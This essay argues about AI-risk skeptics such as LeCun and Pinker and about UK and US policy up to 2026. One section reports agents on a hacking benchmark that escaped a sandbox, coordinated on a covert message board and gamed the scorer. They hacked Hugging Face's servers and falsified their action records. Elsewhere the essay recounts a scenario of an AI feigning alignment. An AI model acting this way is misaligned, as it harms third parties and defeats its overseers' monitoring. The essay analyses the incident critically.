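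LeCun may well have been right that hardly anybody had written the fact down. But people have written a great deal about trays, carts and tablecloths, and a model can infer the general rule from that. Even if the podcast itself became training data, models also handle versions with different objects. Describing a moving table may not be the same as understanding it, but LeCun predicted that a model couldn't learn the fact from text at all, and that prediction failed.

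### World models and JEPA

Companies respond to the data argument by training on video, but LeCun thinks most of them do it the wrong way. A model predicting the next second of a film of a tree in the wind can't determine where each leaf will go. If it must predict every pixel, the prediction with the lowest expected error is an average of all the possibilities, which is a blur. *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of notes on a talk LeCun gave at MIT in 2023, records this as his reason for abandoning generative models altogether.

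His alternative is the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. One network, an encoder, turns what is happening now (x) into a list of numbers that summarises it. An encoder does the same for what happens next (y). A third part, the predictor, then tries to get from the first summary to the second, and it can also take account of an action (a):

> error = distance between Predictor(Encoder(x), a) and Encoder(y)

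Because the system compares summaries rather than pixels, it can leave out a tree's leaves and keep the trunk. Training has to prevent the encoders from giving every input the same summary, which would make the predictions perfectly accurate but useless.

A JEPA that has learned to make good predictions can serve as a world model, an internal representation that lets a system predict how its surroundings will change and what its actions will do. LeCun would use it for planning. The system would imagine various sequences of actions, predict the result of each, and carry out the one with the lowest cost:

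> total cost = (distance from the goal) + (penalties for breaking the guardrails)

Engineers would write both parts of the cost function. LeCun's claim that future machines will be controllable rests on this design, which he calls objective-driven AI. A language model has nowhere to put such a rule, so developers can only train it on examples of good behaviour and hope that the behaviour generalises.

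LeCun's design also accumulates errors. A world model that predicts many steps ahead feeds its own predictions back in, so small mistakes grow. LeCun can answer that a robot would look around after each action and plan again. That is a good answer, but a language model gets the same kind of correction when it runs a program and reads the error message.

LeCun also has money at stake. Constantin (2026), in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*, noted that LeCun's billion-dollar start-up is betting that his competitors' whole approach is wrong. That is a reason to check his arguments carefully, though he was making most of them before he had a company to promote.

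### Why LeCun expects intelligent machines to be safe

In a June 2023 interview with The Hub, a Canadian publication, LeCun argued mainly that making AI safe is an engineering problem, like making jet engines safe. Nobody could have made a turbojet safe in 1930, because nobody had built one yet. Similarly, he said, people find it hard to imagine safe human-level AI because its design doesn't exist.

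LeCun expected engineers to develop advanced AI gradually. They would start with systems much less intelligent than people, keep them in a sandbox (a sealed-off part of a computer), switch them off when necessary and make them smarter in small steps. If they couldn't make such a system safe, they wouldn't build it. He gave the example of nuclear-powered cars and rockets, which people seriously considered in the 1950s and then abandoned as too dangerous.

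LeCun also thinks machines would not want power, because people got that urge from evolution. Baboons and chimpanzees have it too, but orangutans are also intelligent, and he described them as having no desire to dominate anybody. He added that the cleverest people are not generally the ones who want to lead. He also argued that if criminals had powerful AI, the good people, who are more numerous and have more money, would have better AI.

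LeCun expects human-level machines to be built using world models, so his reasons for thinking they will be safe don't depend on doubts about feasibility. He said he disagreed with Hinton about their safety. Hinton had become alarmed when he cut his estimate of the time until such machines arrive from 50 or 100 years to about 20. LeCun replied that he had thought about the question for a long time and did not believe that an intelligent system would necessarily dominate.

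The jet engine comparison is reasonable up to a point. Engineers made flying very safe without first solving every problem in theory, but they did it partly by studying crashes, which works only if the early failures are small enough to survive. LeCun's gradual approach is meant to keep them that small. It depends on people noticing the early failures and slowing down in response, even if a competitor doesn't.

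His opinion of language models makes it harder to believe that people will refuse to build dangerous systems. In the same interview, he called them "intrinsically unsafe", yet companies were already selling them to enormous numbers of people. He bet that within five years the world would abandon them for systems that could reason, plan and take direction. The bet runs until the middle of 2028 and is going badly so far, because language models have learned to reason and carry out plans while remaining autoregressive.

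LeCun's argument about dominance doesn't address Russell's worry, which is that machines will gather resources and avoid shutdown in order to achieve a fixed goal, even without a drive to dominate. LeCun's proposed machine fits that description better than a chatbot does, because it would search for actions that minimize a fixed cost function. Its safety would then depend on whether the engineers had written the right cost function, which was Wiener's worry in 1960. A guardrail that forbids harming people has to define harm in terms that the world model can compute, and a good planner will find any gap in the definition.

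LeCun told The Hub that he had a potential solution, "which we haven't built. So we don't know if it works." A moment later he said he wasn't worried because he had a solution.

### The Munk debate

LeCun gave that interview before a public debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023. The motion was that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio and Max Tegmark spoke for it, and LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell spoke against it.

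LeCun and Mitchell were on the same side for different reasons. A table in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk against LeCun and Mitchell?* (Karl von Wendt, 2023) summarises their positions. Mitchell held that AI would remain below human level for a long time. LeCun thought that superintelligence was possible in the foreseeable future, though important parts were still missing, and that people would keep it under control. He considered the risk equal to that of extinction by an asteroid, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million. Von Wendt openly took the other side, so the table may be unfair to LeCun, but it matches the interview on these points.

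An estimate as low as one in 100 million needs a lot of support. Astronomers can estimate the danger from asteroids because they can count craters and track orbits. LeCun had an analogy with jet engines and a design he hadn't built. Those might justify thinking catastrophe is unlikely, but they can't justify that much confidence.

Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion, and 92% said they might change their minds. Afterwards, 64% supported it. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* lists this as a win for LeCun and Mitchell, because the side that gains votes wins. The voting system failed on the night and the organisers collected the second vote by e-mail, so the three-point change may not reflect a real shift in opinion. Nearly two thirds of those who voted still thought AI was an existential threat.

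### The attack on Hugging Face

Three years later, OpenAI agents had to escape a sandbox before they could hack Hugging Face. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems. It had reduced their usual safeguards and given them a lot of time to think. Some problems were so hard that ExploitGym's creators suspected they were impossible.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, summarised two investigations, one by OpenAI and one by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. The agents had repurposed an internal file-sharing system as a secret message board, where they exchanged 70,000 messages. Of the problems they discussed, 93% were among the hardest 22%. Within hours of finding each other there, they had worked out how to produce the answer to any problem without solving it. They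 then worried that the automatic scorer would detect this.

About 700 of the 1,200 agents on the board joined the attack, mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. One agent found login details for the site and designed a malicious upload that made its server hand over unrelated files, and hundreds of others copied the method. Others altered the records of their actions. An agent that called itself PHASEONE[BIG] often assigned this work.

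*OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's machines, gained full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether its own data was safe. OpenAI didn't discover until 20 July that its agents were responsible.

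LeCun's technical argument describes a process in which errors pile up and nothing repairs them. Such a process shouldn't be able to keep up a complicated attack for days. Many of the agents' attempts may have failed, but they could try again and copy whatever worked for another agent.

LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he had "zero concerns" about this and similar incidents. He called them "totally preventable" and blamed poor design and human oversight. "Those agents are doing exactly what they’ve been asked to do," he said, but the sandboxes were leaky. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, also held OpenAI's management responsible.

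He is very probably right that OpenAI could have prevented it. OpenAI's own report showed that its monitoring was inadequate, and the company has since promised stricter isolation from the internet. But in 2023 LeCun was confident partly because of sandboxes. If one of the richest and most experienced AI companies builds sandboxes that models can escape, and takes a week to notice an escape, we can't assume that people will prevent escapes just because they could. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) pointed out that only a day before OpenAI admitted responsibility, it had described another unreleased model that escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code.

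LeCun's claim that the agents did what they were asked is harder to accept. OpenAI hasn't published the exact instructions, so outsiders can't check the claim against them. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI describes the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The cover-up supports OpenAI's view, because an agent that was only following instructions would have had no reason to falsify its records.

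LeCun is right in the sense that the agents were pursuing a high score, as their training had taught them to do. They also showed no wish to rule anybody, which fits his view that intelligence doesn't bring a desire for dominance. But they broke into another company to pass a test, which is the kind of failure Wiener warned about. If LeCun means that the agents did as they were asked because they pursued the score, he is describing that danger and hasn't given a reason to dismiss it.

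Others drew different lessons from the incident. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told Axios it showed that AI safety could only be solved in the open, with access to AI for every defender. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, wrote that it had tested the idea that friendly AI will protect people from hostile AI, and that the idea "came up short". LeCun had relied on a similar idea in 2023, though he was talking about criminals rather than agents acting on their own. One badly monitored test is too little evidence to settle the matter.

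The incident also supports LeCun in one respect. He expects engineers to make AI safe by learning from limited failures, and this one was limited and led to repairs. People disagree about whether the next failure will also be limited.

### Paris, New York and Seoul

In the autumn of 2026, LeCun was responding to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had called for companies to slow down before they lost control of their models. LeCun gave different reasons in different cities.

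At Sciences Po in Paris on 16 September, LeCun argued from the limits of language models that large-scale cyberattacks or bioterrorism by a superhuman AI were unrealistic in the short term. Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) quotes him as saying that the models are very limited and not a viable path to human-like intelligence. It also reports that he thinks only an AI superior to people could bring about the dangers Amodei described.

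That argument depends on feasibility skepticism, and it would fail if language models turned out to be more capable than he thinks. It is also weaker than it sounds. LeCun said in Paris that an intelligence greater than ours will probably emerge, though not in the next three years. In India that February, asked whether superintelligence would come soon, he had answered "Possibly not in mine", apparently meaning his lifetime. Three years is much shorter than that, and someone who is confident only until 2029 has a good reason to want safety research now. Alliancy's reporter also observed that the world models LeCun wants to build seem to be the ones people should worry about.

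In the New York interview, published on 1 October, LeCun focused on control. He talked about leaky sandboxes and bad oversight, and said little about machine intelligence. He also attacked the people giving the warnings, calling Amodei "deluded" and effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much work on AI risk, "super toxic". He thought that executives who say AI could kill everyone were running "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Seymour makes the opposite complaint, that such warnings are a sales pitch.

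LeCun gave both reasons in Seoul on 12 October. In *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*, Park Ji-eun (박지은, 2026) reported him as saying that AI taking over the world is science fiction and that present AI isn't smart enough to control humanity. Outside mathematics and software, he said, it mostly replays knowledge people have already accumulated. (Those are large exceptions, and the attack on Hugging Face took skill with software.) He also said that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, and that with proper standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. He saw no possibility that a superhuman AI would suddenly appear and take control, because, he said, progress is gradual and happens separately in many fields.

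His remark about fine-tuning is hard to reconcile with his earlier claims. In his slides, he had called language models uncontrollable because their errors compound, and he had told The Hub that they were intrinsically unsafe. If each token has some chance of taking the output permanently off the safe path, fine-tuning can only postpone the failure. LeCun might reply that he meant safety could not be guaranteed, and that fine-tuning is good enough for systems this limited. That would be consistent, but the safety of language models would then depend on their staying limited.

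LeCun said in Paris that governments should regulate uses of AI, such as medicine and transport, under existing laws, and leave the technology itself alone. He would presumably give the same advice about world models. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were not yet a product. The model that led the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI had never released, so rules that apply only once a company puts AI to use would not have covered it.

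## Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander on AI danger, 2019 to 2026

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, agrees with LeCun that intelligence doesn't bring an urge to dominate. Unlike LeCun, he has no AI start-up and no rival design to promote. He has also written about his doubts about language models for years, so anyone can check which of his reasons he kept as the models improved and which he gave up.

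Pinker's main opponent is Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist and blogger who thinks that even the need for a new paradigm wouldn't delay dangerous AI by much. On 20 September 2026, annoyed by Pinker's posts on social media, Alexander challenged him to a public debate. Six days later, Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He called such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool" and said that bets should be about verifiable predictions, not about persuading an audience. He apologised for any offence but stood by his claim that most "doomer" scenarios are preposterous. Alexander answered on his blog, and Pinker published a much longer reply on 23 November.

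### What Pinker expected from bigger models

Alexander dates Pinker's doubts about further progress to 2019, when GPT-2 was new. Pinker explained them at length in June 2022, after he, Alexander, Marcus and others had argued by e-mail about GPT-3. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had collected simple questions that the models got wrong, and Alexander predicted that bigger models would answer them correctly. Marcus partly agreed, conceding in a passage included in SSC Podcast (2022) that GPT-3 was "genuinely better than GPT-2" and more likely to get any given example right.

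Pinker doubted that every new GPT would avoid the blunders of the one before. "Perhaps, though I doubt it," he wrote, arguing that enormous training sets could at best compensate for the lack of a world model. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson published Pinker's essay on his blog, along with his own reply, in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022).

One of the blunders was on an addition problem in which someone puts two trophies on a table and then adds another, and the model has to give the total. Alexander reports that GPT-4 could do this, that GPT-5 did harder problems, and that an unreleased OpenAI model has since solved Navier–Stokes, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. Pinker could say that later models had help from tools and from training in reasoning, which go beyond the scaling he doubted, but GPT-4 could already solve the trophy problem before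 most of that help existed.

Pinker also observed in 2022 that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer their e-mail or to write an article or a legal brief. He put this down to the program's having no way to take in or express intentions. ChatGPT came out five months later, and people were soon using it for all three. (Some of them did it badly. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented.)

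In 2023, by Alexander's account, Pinker noted that the models couldn't work out that someone who was alive in the morning and in the evening was also alive in the afternoon. He added, "I doubt it will improve exponentially." Today's models easily answer that question. The forecast about exponential improvement is harder to judge because it depends on the measure. A score out of 100, for example, can't grow exponentially for long.

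Alexander goes too far when he says that Pinker seems to have found any further rise in intelligence implausible at every stage. In 2022 Pinker expected "just better and better gadgets", which leaves room for a lot of improvement, and he admitted that large networks had already refuted his intuitions. Much of his essay was about a different question, whether children learn language the way GPT-3 did. GPT-3 had trained on half a trillion words, or about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children get pretty good at language after three years. This is good evidence that children learn differently, but little evidence about what the machine can do. Pinker knew that, because he pointed out that aeroplanes also work differently from birds.

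### A quantity or a lot of gadgets

His deeper objection is to how doomers think about intelligence. The September letter lists four arguments, and the first is that doomers treat intelligence as "a quantity of power" and extrapolate it from animals to dull humans, smart humans, AI, and finally a superintelligence that knows everything. Pinker thinks that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it also needs knowledge about the world, which it can get only by observation and experiment.

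In 2022, Pinker defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. A basketball strategy can be intelligent if the team wants to win and stupid if it wants to throw the game. He concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that nobody who wants a good automatic driver cares whether it can also babysit. In a 2023 e-mail, which Hanania published in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*, he said that believers in superintelligence treat IQ as "a magic potion that you can have various amounts of".

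Aaronson admitted that he couldn't define general intelligence, but he described a machine that he thought anyone would call superintelligent: a simulation of Albert Einstein that thinks a thousand times faster than Einstein did. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours. If it could talk to thousands of other accelerated geniuses, people would have little to do except understand and carry out the results. Aaronson argued that if such a machine is possible in principle, whether anyone can build it is an engineering question, not a philosophical one.

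Pinker replied that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein", and that a faster one would only give his bad advice on world government sooner. He also argued that speed hardly helps when the number of possibilities grows exponentially. Suppose it takes n yes-or-no choices to specify a scientific theory. Then:

> time to check every theory = 2^n / (theories checked per second)

In a blind search, a machine that is a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more two-way choices in the same time, because 2^10 is 1,024. But Aaronson's simulated Einstein would have the real Einstein's talent for ignoring nearly all the bad theories even before anyone sped it up.

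Pinker argued more convincingly that experiments limit the speed of science. Clinical trials and particle accelerator experiments take time no matter how fast scientists think, so thinking a thousand times faster won't produce science a thousand times faster. That could slow a superintelligence a good deal in medicine, but it would matter much less in mathematics or hacking, where a computer can test most ideas by itself.

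The two continued in July with Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* Pinker now compared superintelligence to Superman's powers. He argued that anyone could list and recognise those powers, but no single physiology produces them all, and scaling up steroids won't produce them. Aaronson noticed a change from June, when Pinker had called general intelligence meaningless. Pinker now seemed to be saying that superintelligence was recognisable but that nobody could build it. Aaronson saw no physical reason why it couldn't be built. He argued that the width of the birth canal and a shortage of energy had kept human brains small, and that evolution had never optimised them for algebraic number theory.

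Pinker answered that some machines are possible but not worth building. People in the 1960s predicted nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners, and we still don't have them. He asked what anyone would gain by duplicating an entire human when it's hard enough to build a tool that does one thing well. That question now has a partial answer, because customers use the same chatbot to translate, program and write letters. Driving still fits Pinker's view better, since driverless taxis came from companies that spent years working specifically on driving.

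### One factor behind the scores

Alexander starts his reply from common sense. GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point the series will pass us. To show that this is more than a manner of speaking, he turns to IQ research. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, and psychologists call the common factor g. Pinker has long defended g as a measure of differences between people. According to Alexander, researchers have found something similar in rats, primates and birds, and across species it may be a simple function of the number of neurons. (It can't be quite that simple. African elephants have about three times as many neurons as people, though most are in the cerebellum.)

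For AI, Alexander cites Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who he says found that a single factor explains about 80% of the variance in models' scores on benchmarks ranging from grammar and trivia to software engineering. Such a factor, called the first principal component, is the weighted sum of all the scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible.

Pinker had an objection ready in 2022, which was that one can always extract a component like this from scores that correlate. That's true, but the component doesn't have to be big. Suppose there are m benchmarks, scaled so that each varies equally, and that every pair has the same correlation r, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. Then:

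> share of variance in the first component = (1 + (m − 1) × r) / m

If ten benchmarks are uncorrelated, the share is 10%. For it to reach 80%, the correlation between them has to be about 0.78. The figure Alexander cites therefore means that a model's score on one test is a good guide to its scores on the rest, which could easily have been false. On this evidence, it makes some sense to ask for a model's IQ, at least for comparing models, though Pinker wrote in 2022 that it made no sense to ask for the IQ of GPT-3.

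This doesn't mean that a single thing inside the models is improving. If you tested children aged five to fifteen on vocabulary, sprinting and long division, a single factor would explain most of the differences, because the older children are better at everything. That wouldn't show that sprinting and long division use the same mechanism. Newer language models have mostly had more data, computing power and post-training than older ones, and their developers try to improve them at many things at once. The factor may largely measure how much work and money went into each model. Pinker can accept this and keep his view about mechanisms. Alexander can accept it too, because he needs only the forecast that the next generation will be better at nearly everything, which will hold as long as the spending continues and keeps producing improvements.

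The choice of tests also matters. A test on which every model scores zero contributes nothing to the calculation, because its scores don't vary. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage on the AGI test built by Hendrycks and colleagues. If every other model did too, one factor could explain 100% of the variance without reflecting memory at all. This is a problem for Alexander's answer to the complaint that AI is uneven. He expects models that keep improving to eventually overtake people even at what the models do relatively badly, but that assumes their weak skills are improving along with their strong ones.

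The factor also doesn't show where progress will stop. Alexander concedes that progress will eventually level off, but says nobody has a compelling argument for putting the ceiling at any particular point, such as just below human level. That is a fair reply to anyone who claims to know where the ceiling is, but it also means that his 80% can't show that the ceiling is above human level. He also mentions the Epoch Capabilities Index, a sort of IQ score for models that has been rising over time. The index can't test whether a single number is enough to describe a model's abilities, because it gives each model a single number by design.

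Alexander's best argument, which doesn't depend on the factor, comes from a 2017 spoof in which Garfinkel and colleagues argued that no machine could ever be larger than a human, since size has many dimensions. A snake, for example, can be dozens of feet long but only inches high. But a cruise ship is larger than a person in every dimension, so there is no need to weigh height against width. Likewise, a machine that beat people at every mental task would be more intelligent, however one weighted the tasks. Pinker is right that the comparison is vague while people and machines are each still better at something, but he hasn't shown that this will last. A machine could also become dangerous before it beat people at everything, since one of Pinker's better and better gadgets might be very good at designing viruses.

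### Paperclips, viruses and the drumbeat of doom

The paperclip maximiser is an old thought experiment about a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which uses up everything, including people, to make more. IT Home's *哈佛大学心理学家* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the September letter, reports that Pinker thinks such stories confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate and assume that a system would pursue one goal fanatically.

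Pinker had made the first complaint in 2022, writing about people who imagine that a tool will develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". Readers who discussed the essay at *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* were dismayed that he showed no familiarity with instrumental convergence, the technical name for Russell's point about resources and shutdown. That point doesn't require a machine to enjoy power.

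The complaint about fanaticism rests on Pinker's definition of intelligence, which includes balancing several goals against each other. A machine that gave enough weight to human life would not turn people into paperclips, but somebody has to make human life one of its goals and give it that weight. Pinker wrote in 2022 that goals are neither intelligent nor unintelligent and have to come from outside the system. If so, making a machine more intelligent won't correct a bad set of goals.

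In the same letter, Pinker conceded that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and that he hadn't expected AI companies to release products so recklessly. The dangers he now takes seriously are bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without enough constraints. In 2022 his examples had been mass unemployment, unfair sorting of people by their data, and deception. The progress of the models led him to worry about considerably worse dangers, but it didn't change his verdict on extinction.

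He thinks that careful safety engineering helps with these dangers if it comes with independent oversight, accountability and human control, and that stories about doom don't help with any of them. In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he suggested that a constant "drumbeat of doom" makes people give up. *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker’s Chapter “Existential Threats”* quotes his evidence, a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most respondents who thought that our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that the outlook was bleak enough for people to concentrate on themselves and their loved ones.

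The survey is thin evidence, because it can't show that warnings caused the attitude, and people who look after their families may also vote for safety laws. Alexander hasn't given up. According to IT Home, he put the chance of extinction at 20% in June and called for better safety research and for international agreements to slow AI down.

### The dates in "AI 2027"

Pinker (2026) opens *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* by quoting a description of the end of the world from "AI 2027", a scenario that Alexander co-wrote and the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In one of its two endings, a superintelligent AI waits until people believe they have aligned it. It cures most diseases and ends poverty. Then, in mid-2030, it infects almost everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

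Pinker adds that Alexander has put the chance of extinction at between one in five and one in three, which makes it more likely than Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination. He acknowledges that Alexander has given no date for it, but points out that the scenario's "modal (most likely) year" was 2027, which was then about six weeks away.

In the passage Pinker quotes from AI 2027, AI kills everyone in 2030. The year in the title is when the scenario's AI overtakes human AI researchers. Even the most likely year for that can be improbable, since someone who gives 2027 a 20% chance, and every other year less, still thinks there is an 80% chance it won't happen in 2027. Pinker does mention that the median forecasts behind the scenario were somewhat later. If 2027 passes quietly, AI 2027 will have been wrong about timing, as Herbert Simon was about chess, but we will know no more than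 before about whether a superintelligence would be safe. Failed predictions of extinction are also a poor guide, because nobody would be alive to record a correct one.

The complaint about dominance also fits the scenario poorly. The AI's goal is to cover the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, and it treats the remaining people as "too much of an impediment" without having any lust for power. Anyone who rejects this has to explain why such a capable system would have a different goal, or how people would stop it in time.

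### What Pinker's case rests on now

Pinker has given up a good part of his doubt about language models but kept his conclusion about extinction, much as Arthur Samuel did in 1981, so the conclusion can't have depended on that doubt. He still has a more abstract doubt, that any machine could have the unlimited powers he finds in the scenarios. He's surely right that no machine could be omniscient, but the AI in "AI 2027" needs only biological weapons, drones and people who trust it.

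Pinker's other long-standing complaint is about method. In a passage posted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he accused people who worry about existential threats of "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". A long chain of doubtful steps does lower a probability, but Carlsmith's six steps still came to about 5%, which is far from preposterous.

If Pinker became convinced that machines would beat people at every mental task next year, he would have to drop most of what he says about gadgets but could keep everything he says about motives. His case against extinction therefore rests mainly on motives, and the dates in "AI 2027" add very little to it.

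He also wants AI companies held to a higher standard. IT Home notes the irony that many of the people driving the race to release products come from the group that had been warning about the risks. In 2022 Pinker compared the dangers of AI to falls, fires and drownings. He suspected that each danger would need its own mix of policies and patches, and wondered whether any abstract theory of AI safety would help.

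The subtitle of Pinker's November essay includes the phrase "the difference between AI safety and AI doom". The difference is real, because he can consider a company reckless without believing that its products will kill everyone. It is harder to maintain for the unconstrained agents he worries about, because an agent that people can't bring back under control is both a safety problem and the way a permanent loss of control would begin. Pinker also wants independent overseers to watch the AI companies, so his views are not a reason to leave those companies alone.

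## Governments that cited the limits of language models, 2024 to 2026

Pinker wants independent overseers for AI companies, but overseers have little power unless governments give it to them. Between 2024 and 2026, several officials in London and Washington played down the largest dangers of AI, and some cited the limits of language models. Their statements are easy to find, but it's much harder to show that their doubts changed a decision, because the most important decisions came before the statements.

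### The House of Lords inquiry

In July 2023 the Communications and Digital Committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British Parliament, began an inquiry into language models. It heard 41 expert witnesses and chose to look three years ahead. In its February 2024 report, *Large language models and generative AI*, the committee compared the technology's likely impact to that of the internet. But it called concerns about existential risk "exaggerated" and wrote that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate priorities.

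The committee had in mind a loss of control, possibly because people handed it over bit by bit. It thought an existential risk was "almost certain" not to materialise within three years, and "highly likely" not to within ten.

It cited little evidence for this. Phil Blunsom, the chief scientist of Cohere, which sells language models, did not see a strong existential risk from them. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute wrote that the models' abilities were "meaningfully different" from those that such a risk would require. Some surveys of people in the industry gave a 10% chance of human-level intelligence by 2035, while others suggested it was unlikely. Stuart Russell testified that language models were not on the direct path to superintelligence but were "a piece of the puzzle". He said they couldn't yet make and carry out long-term plans, which a system would probably need to do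 to overcome human resistance. But he could not say with any certainty that researchers would take more than 20 years to fix this.

Here doubts about capability did support a conclusion about danger. The conclusion was reasonable as a three-year forecast, and it has held up so far, with about two months left. The ten-year forecast has much less support. A list of things the models of 2023 couldn't do is weak evidence about the models of 2033, and Russell had declined to offer any reassurance even about 20 years.

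British intelligence analysts use a published scale on which "highly likely" means 80% to 90% and a "remote chance" means 5% or less. The committee used several of the scale's phrases but didn't say it was following the scale. If it was, it left a 10% to 20% chance of an existential risk materialising within a decade, at least twice the scale's upper limit for a "remote chance".

### What the committee wanted instead

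The committee thought the government had "pivoted too far" towards a narrow view of AI safety. It wanted more computing power for researchers, more support for start-ups, and faster work on cyberattacks, terrorism, disinformation and images of child abuse. It also worried about regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm, warned it that "speculative claims of AI risk" could help large AI companies win a cartel protected by the government. (LeCun has made a similar charge.)

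The members still recommended mandatory safety tests for the riskiest models, with powers to suspend a release or recall a product, and called it naive to rely on companies' voluntary promises. Such tests would cover many of the systems that worry people who fear extinction. The members treated catastrophic risk, defined as more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage, separately from existential risk. They thought a catastrophe was unlikely within three years but would not rule it out.

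One of the committee's catastrophic scenarios, which now looks prescient, involved language-model agents that could move around the internet semi-autonomously and carry out sophisticated hacks. The committee noted that research suggested nobody had built such agents yet, but that sudden leaps were possible. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face less than two and a half years later.

When the Lords debated the report in November 2024, Lord Strasburger challenged the three-year reassurance. He was "deeply worried" about the breakneck pace of development and the lack of meaningful regulation outside the European Union, according to Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*.

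### The British government's reply

Michelle Donelan, the minister responsible for technology, replied to the Lords committee's non-binding recommendations in April 2024. Donelan (2024) agreed that it was too early for a law aimed solely at language models, and wrote that the government would not "rush to regulate" before it fully understood the risks and the possible remedies. But she expected that every country would eventually need binding rules for the most capable systems. The government's AI Safety Institute would still study loss of control, among other risks. In a second letter, Donelan (2024) pointed out that the institute was not a regulator.

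The reply contains no sign that the government had come to see existential risk as exaggerated. The committee also can't have caused the decision to hold back legislation, because the government had chosen to rely on existing regulators in March 2023, before the inquiry began.

Donelan argued for waiting because a hasty law might impose the wrong measures. That argument doesn't assume the danger is small. The Lords used the history of the car to illustrate the risks of regulating too early and too late. A law of 1865 required someone to walk in front of motorcars with a red flag, while Britain didn't make drivers wear seatbelts until 1983, although the seatbelt dates from 1885. A law written in 2023 could easily have come too early, for example by covering only models above a certain size just before developers found other ways to improve them.

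Acting on a very short forecast also carries a danger. An article in Lawfare criticised Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had argued that AGI was plausible by 2027. The article argues that officials who believe AGI is three years away can justify almost anything, including nationalising laboratories and banning some models, and that such measures could damage the research that safety depends on. It doubts the short forecast but doesn't dismiss the risk, and it treats a longer wait as time to prepare.

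Delaying rules until there is more evidence is therefore reasonable, provided that somebody is collecting the evidence and has said what findings would end the delay. Britain had an institute to collect it, but Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, confirmed to the Lords that there were no agreed warning signs of a catastrophe. Without agreed signs, a government can always say that it needs more evidence. The committee saw this problem and asked the institute to publish warning signs as an immediate priority. Donelan promised an update on new responsibilities for developers by the end of 2024, but her party lost power in July.

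### Sacks and Krishnan after GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Two days later David Sacks, a technology investor who was advising President Donald Trump on AI, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". In the same post, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), he acknowledged strong improvement and didn't say that progress had stopped.

Sacks argued against the prediction of a rapid take-off, in which the leading model improves itself, leaves its competitors behind and quickly becomes a superintelligence. He observed that the best models scored similarly, that companies kept overtaking each other, and that models were specialising in different things. According to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025), he was pleased to see five major American companies competing, but added that "this could change".

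Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, went further, writing on X that the notion of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and was "now effectively proven wrong". Unlike Sacks's argument, this is plainly feasibility skepticism, specifically doubt about timing.

The close race that Sacks described is good evidence that no company had taken off by August 2025, but poor evidence that none would later, since the companies could be just as close together a month before one pulled ahead. A close race isn't necessarily reassuring either, because any of five companies in a hurry could build something it can't control. Donelan had cited the "intense competition" to release more capable systems as a reason for governments to stay vigilant.

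Krishnan's claim needs evidence that progress was too slow for AGI to arrive soon. The reception of GPT-5, which Marcus took as support for his own doubts, is weak evidence of this. Some of the backlash had little to do with the model's ability. Roytburg (2025), in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*, reported that users disliked its colder personality and that OpenAI had to bring back an older model, GPT-4o. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* suggests that OpenAI could have avoided the bad headlines by giving the name GPT-5 to an earlier model, o3. OpenAI had also signalled that bigger models were coming.

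A simple calculation shows how much one disappointing launch should change anyone's mind:

> odds of a stall after the launch = odds before it × (chance of a disappointing launch if progress has stalled / chance of one if it hasn't)

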